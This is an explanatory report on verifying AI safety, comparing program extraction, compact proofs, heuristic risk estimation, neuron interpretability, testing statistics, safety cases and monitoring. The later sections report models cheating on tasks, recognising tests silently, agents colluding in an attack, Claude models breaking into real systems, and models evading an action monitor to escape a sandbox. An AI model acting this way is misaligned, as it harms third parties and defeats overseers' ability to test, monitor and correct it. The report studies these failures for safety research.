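Researchers have pursued three kinds of result. The first is an ordinary program that can replace the network. The second is a proof about the network itself, shortened by using knowledge of its mechanism. The third, and least demanding, is an estimate of how often the network behaves in a given way, which researchers derive from its weights but cannot prove.

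### A program that replaces the network

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to have an AI convert what a network has learned into ordinary code works only if such conversion is possible. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2024) tests this on small problems using MIPS, a method that automatically turns a trained network into a Python program.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a set of numbers that acts as memory. One function, f, computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next item. Another, g, computes the output:

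hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

MIPS first trains networks of different sizes and looks for the simplest one that answers a batch of 65,536 test cases perfectly. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, so MIPS can then convert the network to a simpler equivalent and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next it groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to interpret the clusters as bits or whole numbers. This turns f and g into finite tables, and MIPS then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them.

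In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, as two bits would produce. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. If s is the sum of the two incoming digits and the old carry, the new output digit is 1 when s is odd, and the new carry is 1 when s is at least 2. These two rules are easy to check, whereas the original weights looked random.

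Whole numbers are a little harder to recover. Suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network has stored these whole numbers in a scaled and shifted form.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on lists of integers. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved 19. Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so in all 30 of MIPS's failures a network had learned the task but the extraction failed.

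MIPS depends on hidden states that form bits or whole numbers and on formulas short enough to find. It also tries every way of matching clusters to strings of bits, so the number of possibilities grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better search might help, but a language model's internal activity consists of thousands of continuous numbers, and nobody has shown that it reduces to a few exact symbols.

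A successful extraction makes verification easier because the program replaces the network. A proof then needs to cover only the program, even if the two would disagree on some inputs. But Michaud and colleagues judged the programs MIPS produced by their test accuracy and did not prove them correct. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a current model could probably write more of these programs directly. Extraction would be most valuable for abilities that neither people nor AI can write as code, such as most of what a language model does, and MIPS provides no evidence about those.

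### A proof about the network

General-purpose network verifiers do not require an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation would shorten a proof. They trained small transformers to find the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

With K = 4 and 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. A brute-force proof runs the model on all of them and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of ten numbers it would have to cover more than a billion billion lists.

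An explanation of how the model works lets the proof cover many lists at once. These transformers have a single attention layer, which sets how much each number in the list contributes to the output. Such a model can find the maximum by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. In an idealised version, attention doubles with each increase of 1, and the model outputs the value with the most total attention. For the list 9, 8, 3, 3, the model correctly outputs 9, which gets twice as much attention as the 8. For 9, 8, 8, 8, it wrongly outputs 8, because the three 8s together get one and a half times as much attention as the 9.

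Suppose a proof sorts the lists by their largest value, how often it appears, and the next-largest value. There are only 6,112 such groups. For each group, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the next-largest value fills all the remaining places. If a list has one 9 and the next-largest value is 7, the worst case is three 7s, with three quarters of the attention that the 9 gets. The model is therefore right on the whole group. If the next-largest value is 8, the worst case is a failure, and the proof has to give up the whole group, including 9, 8, 3, 3. Counting ties as errors, different ways of sorting the lists give these results for the idealised model:

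| What the proof distinguishes | Cases to check | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 16,777,216 | 99.86% |
| The largest and next-largest values, and how often each appears | 11,971 | 99.86% |
| The largest value, how often it appears, and the next-largest value | 6,112 | 94.0% |
| The largest and next-largest values only | 2,080 | 93.9% |

Shorter proofs generally prove less, but how much less depends on what they leave out. Leaving out how often the next-largest value appears weakens the result a great deal, but once that count is gone, also leaving out how often the largest value appears hardly weakens it further.

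Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence in the trained transformers that understanding the mechanism shortens proofs. They also found that they could grade an explanation by the tightness of the resulting bound, since an explanation that omits something important leads to a weak bound however convincing it looks. However, they could not much shorten the part of the proof about what the attention layer copies, and the models had none of the other layers that language models use.

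The main obstacle they identified is error without structure. A trained network's weights follow the explained pattern only approximately, and the remainder has no known pattern. Unless a proof computes the remainder's exact effect, it has to assume the remainder does as much damage as possible.

The worst-case limit on the error grows quickly with each layer. Suppose each unit in a layer adds up 64 errors of size e, each multiplied by +1/8 or −1/8. If the signs of the resulting terms are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about e. If the terms all have the same sign, the total is 8e. After three such layers the typical error is still about e, but the worst-case limit is 512e. A limit that grows this fast soon exceeds the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the others, and the proof then establishes nothing. Computing the errors exactly would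 avoid the problem but make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for guarantees about the typical case.

### An estimate that falls short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, pursues guarantees of that weaker kind. It looks for heuristic explanations, which account for the structure found so far and presume that the rest has no systematic effect. In the example above, a heuristic explanation would put the error after three layers at about e. Unlike a valid proof, this estimate would have to be revised if someone later found that the signs do line up. ARC accepts this weakness because the method might work where the worst-case limits are useless.

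One of ARC's test problems is to estimate the share of all true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause in a logical formula, where a clause is a condition such as "x or y or not z". A clause with three variables fails for one assignment in eight, so if ten clauses were independent, about (7/8)¹⁰, or 26 per cent, of assignments would satisfy them all. Clauses that share a variable are not independent. If two clauses share only the variable x, both hold for 78.1 per cent of assignments when x appears in the same form in each, and for 75 per cent when one contains "x" and the other "not x". Independence would give 76.6 per cent, exactly halfway between. Assuming independence is therefore right on average over random formulas, and an estimator can improve on it by taking account of which variables the clauses share. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for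 expectations of random products*, developed much more general methods that compete with random sampling on this problem and several others.

ARC's interest in sampling comes from the problem of rare catastrophes. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) begins with a detector that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophe likely, while training the model to make it unlikely. If they measure the risk by running the model, they learn only from catastrophes that occur. When a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including a failure.

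An estimate derived from the weights could reveal the risk of catastrophe before anyone saw an example. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how ARC hopes to do this. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the network and use it to improve an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They would then train the model to lower that estimate.

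ARC's current work rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any computation that starts from a random input, some "mechanistic" estimator, one that works from the computation's structure, predicts the average output at least as well as sampling does. Matching sampling would by itself be a modest achievement for very rare events, because if the true risk is one in a billion, an estimator that always outputs zero has a smaller average squared error than a sampler with a million inputs. Developers would still need to find distributions on which failure is more common, as Neyman and colleagues propose, or an estimator that is more accurate than sampling.

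The clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes ARC's method for estimating the average output of such a network without running it. The simplest case is a single ReLU unit whose input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an average of 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.06. In a wide network, the inputs to deeper layers are still close to a bell curve because each unit adds up many small contributions. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling both in theory and in experiments.

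Random networks are the easy case because they have learned nothing. Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the remaining step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. Neyman and colleagues had reported some progress on trained networks with two layers.

In December 2026 ARC also learned that one of its conjectures was slightly too strong. The average squared error of sampling falls as 1/n with the number of samples, n, so the sum of this error over every n is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly, passing 14 by the millionth term, but without limit. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true for several problems, including the random formulas described above.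 But an internal OpenAI model, working in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, found a counterexample to the general claim and proved that it was one. The counterexample leaves the original principle intact, but it shows that reasoning from structure cannot always beat sampling even by the small margin needed to keep the total finite.

Such an estimate would also not be a certificate. If the explanation left out a backdoor, the estimated risk would be too low, and no simple program could detect the mistake by checking the arithmetic. ARC hopes that watching all of training would make a backdoor hard to miss.

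### How readable the neurons are

MIPS and compact proofs were first applied to networks small enough to explain. Applying them to large networks, or using heuristic explanations there, requires a person or program to find the structure. For years researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to look, because one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. This complicates proofs, because the autoencoder only approximates the original network and the bound has to include its errors.

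Several findings in 2026 made neurons look more promising. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that researchers can describe a language model's computation with about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) went further and argued that the field had misread its standard examples of superposition.

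Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of those examples in 2019. Cammarata now attributes most apparent mixtures to related meanings that branch off as a neuron develops. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

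Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view in work for the AI company Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

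A convincing label does not show that an explanation is right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They warn that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test explanations against explicit alternatives.

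Cammarata's colleagues did test whether their descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage or a piece of random text would activate the neuron. The researchers then disabled neurons and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

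Those results are strong for interpretability but fall far short of what a compact proof requires. The simulation leaves 27 per cent of the repairable damage unrepaired, and a worst-case argument would have to assume that everything the descriptions miss does the greatest possible harm. In a network with a million neurons, 2 to 4 per cent of the positive and negative halves would be 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained items. The 2.9 per cent is also an average over ordinary text. A mechanism that acts on one passage in a million, such as a backdoor, could vanish completely without noticeably changing that average.

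Larger models may also be harder to cover. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A person reading the network would welcome the smaller share, but the length of a proof is more likely to depend on the number of neurons.

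Even so, neurons would be a better starting point for formal work than a sparse autoencoder, because a statement about a neuron's weights applies directly to the network rather than through a second model. If most neurons do have one main job, researchers could group inputs by those jobs, much as the largest-number proofs group lists. ARC's estimators could also use the English descriptions of neurons as advice, though someone would first have to translate them into mathematics.

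Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using trained methods, and that the neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours. The neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From full explanation to monitoring

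Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that would help formal methods most. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team mainly sought a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact, but now prioritizes research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was making a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering.

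Much of Lindsey's reasoning concerns urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only the written text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. A team could make the change for these reasons and still believe that the original goal was achievable, so the change is weaker evidence against full explanation than it may seem. Still, two leading teams are putting less effort into the complete account that a proof about a language model would probably require.

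*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model is trained to describe an internal state in words and another is trained to reconstruct the state from that description. The description must contain more information about the state for the reconstruction to be more accurate. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

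Training rewards the reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A verifier could not check a sentence such as "the model suspects a test" until somebody defined the conditions on the network's activations that make it true.

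## The view that testing and training are the practical route

Developers release language models without a mathematical definition of the models' internal states. They train a model, test it, correct the faults they find and monitor it in use. Supporters of this approach think it is the only practical way to make a capable system safe, and they expect proofs to play only a minor role.

### The case against relying on proofs

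Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million programmers use. A programmer states a property that should always hold, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and the library tries random inputs to find ones that break it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program that implements it, and between the program and the real world. Errors can enter at each gap, and a proof rarely covers all three.

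Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for current verification tools. Tools that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact also prove things about a different system from the one that actually runs. For example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the standard 64-bit floating-point format, which has no number between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2.

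Guaranteed safe AI proposes to prove things about a system's effects, using a world model and a specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world, and argues that the effort would be better spent on direct threat modelling: listing the harms people fear and asking why each would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a model of human biology that nobody has, and Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

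The objection is strong where the science is missing. It is weaker in a case like a cart approaching a wall, because engineers can measure the braking distance. A threat model also depends on beliefs about the world, which its writers may leave unstated.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software could replace general-purpose AI. Hand-designed programs will not match machine learning at what it does best, so people will still use trained systems for those tasks and will have to manage the risks. Restricting AI to the role of a tool would not last either, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification to be one of several methods, but objects to exaggerated claims about how much of the problem it could solve.

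### Access to every weight

In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope claimed that neural networks are already white boxes, because developers can easily read and change every weight. Training depends on this access. An algorithm calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, which nobody can do with a human brain.

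Critics replied that having access to a trained network does not mean understanding it. The network is like a program with billions of unlabelled settings and no documentation, and researchers can spend months working out what a small part of one does. Being able to adjust a device is also different from knowing how it works, since a sealed box covered in knobs may be easy to adjust but impossible to understand.

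Belrose answered that developers can align models well enough by adjusting them, and that interpretability is a bonus. The real disagreement is about whether adjustment is enough, because a network that developers can adjust but not predict is a black box whatever they call it. Adjustment can improve only a score that somebody can calculate. If a model gets higher scores by misleading its graders, the algorithm that adjusts it will make it more misleading.

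### How developers build confidence

In a common form of training on feedback, people compare two answers to the same request. A second network learns to give each answer a score, r, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 73 per cent. Developers then train the language model to write answers with higher scores. For programming and similar tasks, an automatic test can provide the score. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design such tasks carefully because a model can find an unintended solution that earns a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

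Evaluations measure how the trained model behaves on set tasks. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make it fail. The security company Gray Swan has held 19 public red-teaming competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that between 0.3 and 11.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in its November 2026 contest, depending on the model. Even the lowest rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

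Developers can monitor a model once it is in use. The monitor is often another language model, which reads an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and can block an action or alert a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

### What 10,000 clean trials establish

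Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials show no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03 per cent, because any higher rate would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. That limit still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

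| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the trials cannot show this. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the kind of failure. A company might accept 300,000 clumsy translations, but not 300,000 attacks on other people's computers.

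The limit also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that the testers never thought of, and the model fails on a tenth of them. The true failure rate is then at least 0.1 per cent, more than three times the limit, even though the model passed every trial. Even small differences between the trials and real use can change the results. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. The difficulty of the trials matters too, as Thaman (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

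A model that recognises tests weakens the limit further. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, where its failure rate is f. If it does not recognise a share q of the tests, its failure rate in testing is q × f, and 10,000 clean trials limit only this product to 0.03 per cent. If q is 1 per cent, f could be as high as 3 per cent, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials put no limit on f. Testers cannot find q just by reading what the model writes, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

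The trials may not even be independent. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When runs influence one another, a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one.

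Finally, testers can count only the failures they notice. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore builds loopholes into programming tasks and uses software to check whether an agent exploited them. This makes the count reliable for those loopholes, but not for any the designers overlooked.

### A certificate based on sampling

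*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a standard for AI modelled on the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. Testers then use sampling to estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without looking inside the system, and it passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate.

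The estimate comes from a method called RoMA. For an image classifier, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one picture and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

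Assuming a bell curve makes it possible to estimate the rate of rare failures from a small sample. Suppose 1,000 altered copies give an average wrong-answer confidence of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the average, and only about one value in a billion on a bell curve lies beyond that point. But 1,000 values cannot show whether the curve still holds so far from the average. If one altered copy in 10,000 exceeded the threshold for some unrelated reason, the sample would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The true failure rate would then be about 100,000 times the estimate.

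The margin of error creates another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, which requires a sample of

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* uses a target of one failure in a billion with 99 per cent confidence. The margin alone must then be no more than one in a billion, so n is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

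RoMA has accurately estimated much more common failures. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1 per cent of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. In a language-model test with random typing errors, it estimated that 94.44 per cent of altered inputs were safe, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of over 5 per cent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

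The proposal's main example, an automatic braking system for cars, illustrates the procedure but does not certify a real system. The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. The first stage could still be useful, because an authority would have to state publicly how much risk it accepts before seeing a developer's results.

### From evidence to a safety case

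A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and several AI developers now include it in their safety policies.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it were both as stealthy as the most skilled people and sufficiently aware of its situation. It also claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, citing tests on related tasks as evidence. If both claims are true, the model could not have caused severe harm in this way, so anyone who doubts that conclusion must doubt at least one of the claims.

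Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months examining the argument. *Lessons from External Review* credits DeepMind with an unusually clear public case but finds serious gaps in it. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It had supported the claim about stealth with little more than an analogy to human employees, arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled of them from sabotaging a company, so an AI would need similar skill.

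*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and that causing this required no stealth. The reviewers also cite a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, though this falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. These accidents show that one mistake in the right place can do great damage before oversight has time to work, though they do not show that a deliberate saboteur would go unnoticed. Direct threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers to a formal world model, can evidently also miss important cases.

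Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that, in safety cases for advanced AI, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Aviation safety cases also cover the engineering decisions that made the aircraft safe, starting from early development. An AI developer could similarly strengthen its case, without needing a proof, by including decisions about training, such as steps to limit what a model learns about weapons.

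### The record in 2026

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one of its 25 scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

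The low figure is good evidence for the empirical approach, since OpenAI achieved it in an opaque model without a proof. Developers can also reduce cheating by changing the task. Thaman found that simple measures to close loopholes cut the rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without making agents less successful. But that still means about eight cases of cheating in every 1,000 similar tasks. The measurements are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

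AISI found that all five leading models it examined cheated in cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and classifies 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many total uses they came from, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

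Some of the most serious incidents happened during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds before release.

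Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. These involved six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would contain no incident about 65 per cent of the time. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

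In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so testing had found them but training had not removed them.

Monitoring is supposed to catch what testing and training miss, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

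A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI also had models try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

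That model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. The result shows that monitors given only a model's actions can miss escapes, but it does not show how often a released model would attempt one unprompted.

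AISI paused its own riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. It resumed most of its testing in the autumn with real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Controlling internet access doesn't depend on a model behaving well or on anyone being able to read its reasoning, but engineers must configure the connection correctly, and in the incidents at Anthropic the connection was misconfigured.

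## Does designed structure make a system less capable?

Sutton's well-known argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) supports Hatfield-Dodds's view that hand-designed programs will not match machine learning at what it does best. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a field into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a rival method that scales up search or learning overtakes theirs. Sutton's main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system and make the extra computation harder to use. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

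Sutton argues against building in knowledge about the content of a problem, such as ready-made ideas of space or objects, not against all designed structure. Search is one of the two methods he says win, and people design search procedures and can inspect them. He allows an exception even for built-in knowledge, noting that modern vision networks still use convolution, a design that applies the same small filter across the whole picture. His argument concerns only performance over the long run, so built-in knowledge may still work better on a fixed budget. He does not discuss what it would take to verify a system, or whether a separate check on its output would reduce its performance.

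Designed and trained systems have since competed in chess, driving, weather forecasting and competition mathematics, which allows a closer test.

### Chess

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. It judged each position with a formula that people had designed. Stockfish, a program that has dominated computer chess for years, worked in the same general way until 2020.

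The chess program's search, called alpha-beta, looks ahead through possible moves and replies and skips those that cannot affect the choice. Suppose move A guarantees White an advantage of 0.3 pawns. While examining move B, the program finds a reply that leaves White with only 0.1. It can discard B without considering any other reply, because Black can already make B worse than A. This shortcut never changes the result. But the search has to stop somewhere, and the program then needs an evaluation, a number estimating how good the position is.

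In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to supply that number. The old evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand, while the network learned from the scores that searches had given to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network gained about 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points higher should score

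1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, so an advantage of 93 means scoring 63 per cent instead of 50.

The developers kept the handwritten evaluation for three more years, partly in the hope that it would lead to further inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it did not. According to the note on its removal, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), it was probably the best of its class but unimportant for the engine's strength, although it made up roughly a quarter of the code. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version without it.

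DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, had already played without handwritten evaluation. It learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Leela Chess Zero, an open project, uses the same method. Both have a larger, slower network than Stockfish and search differently. Their search visits promising moves more often and averages the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches.

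*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much search contributes to a chess program's strength. The researchers also trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move, so it could play without looking further ahead. All the ratings below come from one tournament between programs. "Without search" means the program compares the legal moves using only its network's estimate of their value.

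| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | 2,299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds a move | | 2,935 |

Search added more than 400 Elo points to the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela, even though they considered only 400 lines of play per move. The transformer was rated 636 points below Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 2.5 per cent against it. The transformer did not search during play, but its 15 billion training examples came from Stockfish's searches.

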